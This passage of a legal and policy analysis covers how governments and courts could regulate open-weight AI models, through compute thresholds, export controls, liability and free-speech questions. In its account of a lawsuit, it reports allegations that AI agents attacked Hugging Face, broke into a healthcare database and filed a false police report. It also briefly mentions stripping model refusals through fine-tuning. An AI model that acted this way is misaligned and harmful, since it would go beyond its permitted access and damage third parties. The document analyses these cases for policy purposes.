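| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

The NTIA offered the grid as an example of how to decide, not as a policy. In the grid, "models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models of certain kinds, and "fine-tuning" means controlling how customers retrain closed models through an online service.

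The laboratory trial at Active Site, in which few beginners completed the core tasks with or without AI, gives little reason to place the models of mid-2025 in the grid's first two columns. No comparable trial has tested newer models. The grid gives a reason to restrict materials when that would be easier than restricting models, as Greenblatt proposed for synthetic DNA.

Its main weakness is that it doesn't show what the person could have done without the model, or whether a closed model with safeguards would have helped as much. Officials would have to answer those questions separately before concluding that open weights were the problem.

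The government never adopted such a system in full. The NTIA had warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI still does some of the monitoring, and has measured the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But its published assessments of these models do not include a score at which the government would act.

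### Laws based on training compute

Biden's order also required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not forbid publishing weights. Later laws also used compute thresholds but imposed different duties.

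| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Report training, security and test results | Same duties as closed models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Exempt from some duties below the threshold only | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million in training costs | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No exemption | Vetoed in September 2024 |
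| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety policies and test results, report incidents | No exemption | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to SB 53 | No exemption | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

These thresholds are harder for open-weight models to reach than the models' total size suggests. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, a model like Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters for each token, would need about 40 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach 10^25 operations and 400 trillion to reach 10^26. Reinforcement learning would add to the count. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model that caused alarm in 2025, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24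 operations, which is below every general threshold in the table.

The NTIA had already warned against relying on such numbers. It pointed out that Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, even though only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition. It suggested using compute as a first filter, then looking at the training data, the number of users and test results.

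### Where the European exemption ends

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can present evidence that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but then the Commission must justify the decision by the model's abilities, its number of users or similar criteria.

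The Act's open-source exemption applies only to models without systemic risk. Developers who qualify need not write the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and for companies building on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer has the same duties whether or not the weights are public. These duties include testing the model with simulated attacks, reducing the risks identified and reporting serious incidents.

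To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it requires companies with many users to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot and Meta have licences with this requirement, so models released under those licences would probably not qualify.

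The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the duties would stay with the original developer, who can no longer do anything about the modified copy. The law can therefore make a developer consider malicious fine-tuning before release, but it can do little about it afterwards.

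Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want European regulators to ensure that closed models do not face strict scrutiny while equally capable open-weight models escape it. The EU AI Act treats both alike above 10^25 training operations. But an open-weight model trained efficiently enough to stay below that threshold could match a closed model that used more compute, and it would escape the stricter rules unless the Commission used its power to designate it as posing systemic risk. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

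The Act's voluntary code of practice also contains a relative rule, which asks developers to protect a model's weights from theft unless people can already download a more capable model. This exemption makes sense for the theft of a single model, since a thief could download a better one. But each stronger open-weight release also reduces the number of closed models that the code asks developers to protect.

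### From proving safety to publishing tests in California and New York

SB 1047 would have put the heaviest burden on developers. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, argued that the most powerful models could soon enable catastrophes, and that their developers should have to take precautions before then. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

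Supporters of open weights objected most to the rules on modified copies. The original developer would have remained responsible for a copy unless somebody spent at least $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations on retraining it. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but amendments limited this to copies under their own control.

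The bill included a test of marginal risk, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other models covered by the bill did not count as "elsewhere", so the baseline was close to web search, and a developer could not justify a release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model. This would have prevented the gradual build-up of risk that can occur when each model is judged against those already released, but it would also sometimes have blocked releases that added almost no risk.

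Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. The first objection is sound, but a law that covers only some dangerous models can still be useful. The objection is as much a reason to add other criteria to the compute threshold as it is to veto the bill.

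A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which requires disclosure rather than proof of safety. Large developers must publish a policy for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the same disclosures as opening an online service. It does not count harmful information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so the baseline is again a world without AI.

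Under SB 53, a developer could publish a model with worrying test results if it reported them honestly and followed its own policy. The duty to report incidents is also less useful for open-weight models, because developers cannot see how their models are used on other people's computers.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was stricter than California's SB 53. It banned releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered some models distilled from larger ones, even if they used less compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

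The state laws may already exclude some models they were meant to cover, since Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### Why export controls left out published weights

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026, Berkeley Technology Law Journal). The United States has mostly used them to keep advanced AI chips from China. The Biden administration also considered controlling the models themselves. In *Curbing Code*, the Washington think tank CEPA reported early signs that officials would base the limits on computing power, and asked how anyone could restrict the movement of software, especially open-source software.

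In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not apply to published weights. American export law has long excluded most information that is already public, and a licence that names the recipient makes little sense for a file anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that this left most open-source AI outside the controls. The department also reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. It exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model as well.

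Critics saw a "paradox" in requiring a company to get permission to send its secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to give them to the whole world. The exemption was still defensible if the best open-weight models were much less dangerous than the best closed ones, as the department believed, but it would have become harder to defend as the gap narrowed. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the exemption was never tested in this way.

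Extending the rule to published weights would have had serious drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access. It adds that export controls do little about domestic misuse, and it recommends deciding on each model separately. That recommendation is reasonable, because a blanket rule would treat a small translation model the same way as GLM-5.3, but it requires an authority that can test models quickly.

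### Where controls could still work

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. According to Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, this was the first American export control on a model rather than on chips, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

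The government could make a company withdraw a closed model within days, which nobody could do with GLM-5.2. But CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at building exploits, so its release did not make the withdrawal order pointless.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints", because developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. The possible places to intervene differ greatly in how much they would hinder an attacker:

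- **Chips.** A shortage of advanced chips can slow the training of the next model, but has no effect on existing ones. The White House's accusation that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, if true, shows that these controls leak.
- **Access to closed models.** Blocking mass distillation could deprive a foreign developer of training data. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes how Anthropic tried to do this in October by stopping users from editing conversation histories to extract the model's reasoning.
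- **Unpublished weights.** A government can require a licence before a domestic developer shares them, but it has no such power over a developer in another country.
- **Hosting companies.** They can remove a model or monitor its users. This would affect businesses and less skilled criminals more than attackers who run a copy on their own machines.

The United States can act on the Chinese models that currently lead at the first two points, before release, and at the last point, after release, within its own territory. None of these actions would remove existing copies.

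### American open-weight models and the White House review

The Trump administration has generally favoured open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for encouraging them and let developers decide whether to publish them. But *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-weight models were missing from the White House's August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

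In June 2026 Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies how the tests would work. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework asks developers to submit only closed American models that achieve state-of-the-art results on hacking benchmarks. Submission is voluntary, although some people in the industry thought releasing a model without it would be risky. American open-weight models are exempt, but may face review later if their capabilities jump.

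Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. Without the text, outsiders cannot check what evidence, if any, persuaded officials that open-weight models needed less scrutiny.

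One possible reason is that American open-weight models were well behind closed ones. Amazon's Ergo, released in December, matched closed models from about six months earlier, so the government might already have tested something more capable. But testing before release is most valuable for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them if a problem turns up later. A review that follows a jump in capability would therefore be of little use after publication.

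Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should not be excused from reducing foreseeable risks. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, likewise proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. That requirement would be simple to apply to a company that sells in the United States, but much harder to apply to a foreign laboratory that only posts files online.

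### Measures against Chinese models

American officials have considered much harsher treatment for Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would in effect block American access to their technology without a licence. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, officials were discussing procurement restrictions, regulatory pressure and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them.

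Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that sanctions were "on the table". By then, more than 230 companies and organisations had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in warning against broad restrictions on open models. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It had narrower measures in place, such as a defence law requiring the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products from its systems.

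Removing DeepSeek from military computers protects against espionage and hidden flaws, and sanctions over distillation would punish alleged theft. Neither measure depends on showing that the models help people make weapons or break into networks, and neither would stop a criminal from downloading them. A ban might make Americans somewhat less safe if defenders lost access to models that attackers kept using, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests.

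Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes restrictions partly for this reason. It recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and a focus on the firms that provide access to models. Focusing on those firms is a good way to reach most ordinary users, but it misses careful attackers, who would run models on private machines.

### China's position

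The Chinese government has supported open models as part of its industrial policy and diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for international cooperation on open-source AI, and Xi also backed open source in a speech a year later.

China's binding rules mostly concern services. The measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering certain services to the Chinese public. They exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The measures therefore place a burden of proof on companies that run chatbots, but set no separate test for publishing a model's weights.

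The voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, goes further. It covers the misuse of AI for weapons and the way flaws in a published model can spread to products built on it. In practice, companies still decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to publish. DeepSeek made the most detailed public attempt to set a rule for this, in a policy it published and then took down.

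### Whether to act before there is proof

Some argue for acting early because nobody can undo a release. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in *Beyond the Binary* that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. It wants developers to show that a model is safe enough before they publish its weights. The NTIA agreed that a release is irreversible but thought that acting too early had its own drawbacks, including the loss of evidence needed to decide well.

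An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose that three months of testing before release would cost society $1 billion in delayed benefits. There is a 2% chance that the model would cause $100 billion of harm, and the tests would catch the danger four times out of five. Testing would then prevent:

**0.02 × 0.8 × $100 billion = $1.6 billion**

of expected harm, which makes the delay worthwhile even though the model is probably safe. Now suppose that attackers could do three-quarters of the same damage with a foreign model that is already available. Testing would prevent only $400 million of harm, and the delay would cost more than it saved.

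Released weights cannot be recalled, which is a strong reason to test a model that would be the first of its kind, and a weaker one if people can already download similar models. This also justifies testing more easily than it justifies a permanent ban. A strict requirement that developers prove safety would block almost every release, because no experiment can show that every possible attack will fail. Critics, however, would struggle to prove marginal risk before release, when developers hold most of the evidence. A law could ease that problem by requiring developers to run and disclose specified tests, while leaving regulators to justify any ban. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their testing, but lets them choose most of the tests and gives the state no power to stop a release.

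A different approach is to promote safer domestic models. Hedlin argues that the United States has the researchers and computing power to find better ways to remove dangerous capabilities from open-weight models, and could spread those methods by publishing its own models. Writing in Just Security in August 2026, Schiffer adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever the US government does, so ending American development of them would push these users towards Chinese models.

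Hedlin makes three proposals. First, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards for performance and safety, paying only on delivery. Second, federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would prefer American open-weight ones, building on the Energy Department's existing Genesis Open Models Initiative. Third, closed developers would sell American open-weight companies the right to distill their models. Hedlin thinks that having its own strong open models would help the United States negotiate safety standards with China, since both countries would then be accepting limits on models they had.

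The payment scheme has the advantage of making developers prove safety to earn money, without banning those who fail. But it would do little to deny attackers dangerous tools, because they can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and those who already have Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it after a safer American model was released. The benefit would have to come from other developers copying the safety methods, or from ordinary users moving to models that are harder to misuse by accident. The scheme would also depend on safety methods that work. Filtering has shown promise for biology in small models, but nobody has shown that it can remove hacking skills from a model that is good at programming. If the money went to more capable models before such methods existed, the programme could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

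## What a court would require as proof

A judge has to settle a particular dispute on the evidence the two sides bring, whereas officials can restrict a technology because they think it is probably dangerous. Three kinds of case could put the claims about open-weight models before an American court.

| Case | Who carries most of the burden | Main factual question |
|---|---|---|
| A suit to stop development or release | The people who want it stopped | Is the threatened harm serious and likely enough to justify an order? |
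| A suit for damages after an attack | The injured person | Did the release cause this injury? |
| A challenge to a law that restricts release | The government, if weights count as speech | Is the danger real, and would the law reduce it? |

In most civil cases, a party must show that a fact is more likely true than not. That standard does not set how large a risk must be. A judge could find it more likely than not that a release creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. The judge would still have to decide whether that chance justifies an order, and the law sets no numerical threshold for that decision.

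### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful: building AI that improves itself; developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence; deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks; deploying systems that hack other people's computers; and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or property.

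Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The plaintiffs allege that other AI agents tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then quote the companies' warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

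A judge can usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. These statements help to prove that the company knew of a danger, but they are weaker proof of how likely the danger is, because an executive's estimate is not a measurement.

The plaintiffs want an order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

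The advocacy groups must first show standing, the right to bring the case at all. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss if the organisation was serving its existing mission and not just preparing to sue. The groups have a plausible argument, though the companies can dispute why they diverted the resources.

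State attorneys general have an easier route because they can sue in the public interest. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked in September for an order barring it from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports that after Florida's request, OpenAI announced it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The timing alone does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause.

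As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the non-profits' case and no response from the companies. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of safety problems stronger than the case for a freeze. That seems right. Before granting a temporary order, a California judge weighs the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A freeze would cost the companies a great deal and would not bind their Chinese competitors. The judge might also decide that such a broad economic question belongs to the legislature.

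### What the freeze would mean for open weights

The plaintiffs' introduction treats frontier systems as one group, and the reported terms of the order do not separate open-weight models from closed ones. The order would freeze capability without restricting access, so OpenAI could apparently still publish the weights of GPT-6 Astra, which was already out when the groups sued. The incidents described in the introduction involve agents acting without human direction, not criminals misusing downloaded models.

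A ruling would therefore provide little evidence about whether publishing weights is dangerous. It could still affect a later suit over a particular release if the judge explained how likely a catastrophe must be before a court will act. The plaintiff in that later suit would have to sue before publication, because a court order cannot recall published weights. At that point, the developer would hold most of the evidence and nobody would yet have suffered an injury.

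### A death after an attack with a modified model

A suit for damages concerns harm that has already happened. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a hobbyist removes the refusals and posts the altered copy online. A criminal uses the copy to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies because treatment is delayed, and the family sues the developer for negligence. The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the death.

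California law imposes a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring others. Courts can make exceptions after considering, among other things, how foreseeable the injury was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and how burdensome a duty would be. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but they may have one if their own conduct created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to listeners who raced to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers chasing him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and the court held the station liable.

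The family would argue that publishing the weights created the danger. The developer would answer that it published a general tool, which two strangers then altered and misused. Courts have accepted similar defences. After the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings, federal appeals courts rejected suits against companies that made fertiliser products of the kind used in the bombs. Both courts considered the crime too remote from the manufacturer's conduct.

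The family's best reply is that AI developers have foreseen this misuse in detail. Thousands of altered models are available on Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself retrained gpt-oss to see what an attacker could do. An intervening crime usually does not protect a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. A developer's safety tests can therefore become evidence against it. But a developer that ran no tests would not necessarily escape liability, because a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have known.

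The family would also have to show what reasonable care required. They might point to filtering the training data, giving defenders early access or keeping the weights private. Each raises a factual question, since filtering might not have removed the hacking skill and two weeks' notice might not have been enough for the hospital.

### Whether the attack would have happened anyway

The dispute over baselines matters to causation. The family must normally show that the patient would have lived if the developer had acted with reasonable care. If the criminal would have succeeded with an older model, the release did not cause the death under the ordinary test.

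Suppose the family argues that reasonable care meant not publishing. If all they know is how often such attacks succeed, and the new model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, they can calculate:

**chance that the release made the difference = (success rate with it − success rate without it) / success rate with it**

The table applies this to the invented cyberattack figures used earlier for marginal risk, in which 10% of attempts succeed with the new model.

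| What the criminal would otherwise have used | Success rate without the release | Chance that the release made the difference | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2% | 80% | Yes |
| The same model as a guarded closed service | 4% | 60% | Yes |
| Existing open-weight models | 9% | 10% | No |

The release must more than double the success rate for the probability that it caused a given success to pass 50%. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied the same arithmetic under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a drug and birth defects.

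The rule can let real harm go uncompensated. Of 200 attempts a year, 20 succeed with the new model and 18 would have succeeded with existing ones. The release causes two extra successful attacks and $20 million in damage, but no victim can show that their attack was one of the two. If web search is the right baseline, the rule can instead compensate too many people. All 20 victims could recover, although four of the attacks would have happened anyway.

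Evidence about the particular criminal could outweigh these averages. Logs might show that he failed repeatedly with an older model and succeeded an hour after downloading the new one. In suits over closed models, the developer may have the relevant conversations. The parents of a California teenager who died by suicide are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT for negligence and defective design, among other claims, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. If an attacker ran a downloaded model, the victim would have to rely on investigators finding the attacker's computer.

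Courts sometimes relax the ordinary test. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the person who started one cannot escape liability by blaming the other. The comparison with AI models is imperfect because both fires reached the house, while the older model was not used. In asbestos cases, California does not require a victim to identify whose fibres caused the cancer. This resembles the argument Williams and colleagues made about developers matching each other's releases. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the state's Supreme Court let a plaintiff who could not identify the maker of a drug sue several manufacturers, with each one's liability based on its market share. That approach suits AI models less well because their abilities differ, while the pills were nearly identical.

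### The proposal to make developers pay for catastrophes

Gopal and colleagues, who ran the 2023 influenza hackathon, wanted legislation to change these rules. They expected that, even under the draft EU AI Act, the unknown person who altered a model, rather than its original developer, would be liable for a pandemic. They proposed that developers who publish weights or fail to protect them from theft pay for foreseeable catastrophic damage, whoever carries out the attack.

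Under the plan proposed by Gopal and colleagues, lawmakers would set a threshold in deaths or economic damage, such as a fraction of the toll of COVID-19. Liability would require evidence that the risk was known, but would cover indirect as well as direct contributions. Developers would have to buy insurance or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would charge more for more dangerous models and less for models that outsiders had tested thoroughly. Gopal and colleagues compare this with the rules for nuclear power plants, whose owners pay for accidents regardless of fault. They would let lawmakers cap liability, as Congress did for nuclear power.

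The proposal has an advantage over a negligence suit, because the price would affect the decision before anyone was hurt. It would also give developers a reason to pay for good tests without requiring the government to choose the tests.

Gopal and colleagues quote the objection that developers "cannot realistically monitor for and prevent misuse" after release. This is true, but developers can still decide whether to release. A stronger objection is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that full cover may not be available at any price. Mandatory insurance would then amount to a ban unless lawmakers set a cap, and the public would bear any losses above it.

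The plan would also cover only cases where weights get out. A developer whose closed model gave a terrorist the same help would not face this liability, although the victims would be no better off. The plan doesn't clearly settle what happens when an attacker had several equally good models to choose from. Gopal and colleagues argue that a model makes public information easier to use, which is a good reason to compare it with web search but doesn't show how much one more model adds. Finally, the threat of liability would do little to deter a foreign developer with no assets that an American court could reach.

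### How European liability rules differ

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it once the person shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose relevant evidence. These rules would help the patient's family, but the court would still have to consider what caused the death.

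The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published a model for research would have a better claim to this exemption than a company that published weights to attract paying customers. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the new version. The hobbyist might therefore be liable, and the family would have to argue that the original was already defective, perhaps because its safeguards were too easy to remove. The European Commission also proposed another directive to ease negligence claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

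### Whether weights count as speech

A developer could also go to court to challenge a law against publishing weights. The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so the developer would first have to show that publishing weights is speech. Three decisions about computer code are the closest precedents.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program without the export licence the government required. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that his source code was protected expression, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so *Bernstein* is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but said that its practical function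 also affects how far the government can regulate it.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed.

Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code because they are produced by training, not written by people, and nobody can read billions of them as an argument. But researchers publish and study weights to learn how models work, which supports treating their publication as scientific communication. No court has settled whether weights are speech. Even if they are, *Corley* suggests that a ban could survive if it targets what the weights can do.

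Whether a court treats model weights as speech would largely determine how much evidence the government needs. If weights are not speech, a law restricting them would probably stand as long as legislators had some rational basis for it. If they are speech and the law targets their function, the government would have to show that the danger is real, not conjectural, and that the law would reduce it without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban aimed at the information in a model, such as facts about viruses, could face an even stricter test.

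Under either speech test, the developer could ask what a ban would achieve if attackers could download a similar Chinese model. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies showed correlation rather than causation, and the effects they found were small and no different from those of other media, such as cartoons.

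To defend a restriction on publishing weights, the government would probably cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). There the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that a particular lesson would lead to an attack. It deferred considerably to the government's judgement about national security. But that law covered help coordinated with known groups, while published weights are available to anyone.

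### How judges review an agency's evidence

If a federal agency imposed the restriction, a developer could also argue that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The judge would ask whether the agency had considered the important evidence and objections and had reasonably connected the facts to its decision, rather than decide from scratch whether open weights are dangerous. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still generally defer to an agency's reasonable scientific predictions. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court said an agency need not have perfect data or commission its own studies.

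Some statutes require more proof. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Supreme Court overturned a workplace limit because the agency had not first found a significant risk. The leading opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes might be. The agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but not that any given worker would probably die. A similar statute for AI would allow regulators to act on a small chance of catastrophe if they had good evidence for their estimate of that chance.

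For open weights, an agency could use CAISI's tests to show what models can do, but it would still need to explain why a restriction would help when other models were available. If the Commerce Department imposed the restriction, challengers would also quote the 2024 finding by its own NTIA that the evidence did not justify restrictions. An agency can change its position, and the models have changed greatly since then, but it must give good reasons for departing from its earlier findings. Congress has exempted export controls from most of this kind of review, so a developer challenging a ban on exporting published weights would depend mainly on constitutional arguments.

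### Which expert evidence a judge would admit

A judge decides whether an expert may testify before anyone decides whether to believe the testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges consider whether others can test the expert's method, whether others have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. The side presenting the expert must show that the method is probably reliable and that the expert applied it reliably to the case.

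California's courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A dental implant company with about $100,000 in annual profit wanted compensation for a failed clinical trial. Its expert assumed the company would have become an industry leader and estimated its lost profits at $200 million to more than $1 billion. The state's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate as speculative.

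A benchmark score would probably be admissible as evidence of what a model can do. ExploitBench has fixed tasks and scoring rules, and others can repeat it. GLM-5.2's similar scores in two government assessments would give the judge a rough idea of how much scores vary. But the judge could exclude an expert's claim, based on the score, that a model caused the attack on the hospital. The benchmark did not test that network or that criminal, so the claim may go too far beyond the data. If the benchmark is private, the other side would want to inspect questions that the testers need to keep secret. The judge could let the other side's experts see them under a confidentiality order.

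An uplift trial is better evidence of what a model adds for its users. Active Site's randomised laboratory trial used a method that would probably satisfy either test, but its result would not prove much for either side. Taken at face value, its ratio of 1.42 for a typical task implies about a 30% chance that AI made the difference to a given success, which is too low for a plaintiff to prove that it did. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, gives about 62%, so a developer could not use the trial to prove that AI had no important effect. The judge would also ask how well a trial of beginners using closed models from 2025 fits a case about a stronger open-weight model and a trained attacker.

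Forecasts would face the most serious challenge. Righetti's estimate of deaths has a very wide interval and depends on guesses about motive, and nobody can check its error rate against a long record of similar events. The other side would point out that forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would succeed in the Active Site trial. A judge might admit a forecast that stated its assumptions clearly, especially in a case without a jury, but could give it little weight. Anyone suing to prevent a catastrophe would have particular difficulty because the case depends on a forecast. An agency writing a regulation has more freedom, since the courtroom rules on expert testimony do not govern the evidence it can consider.
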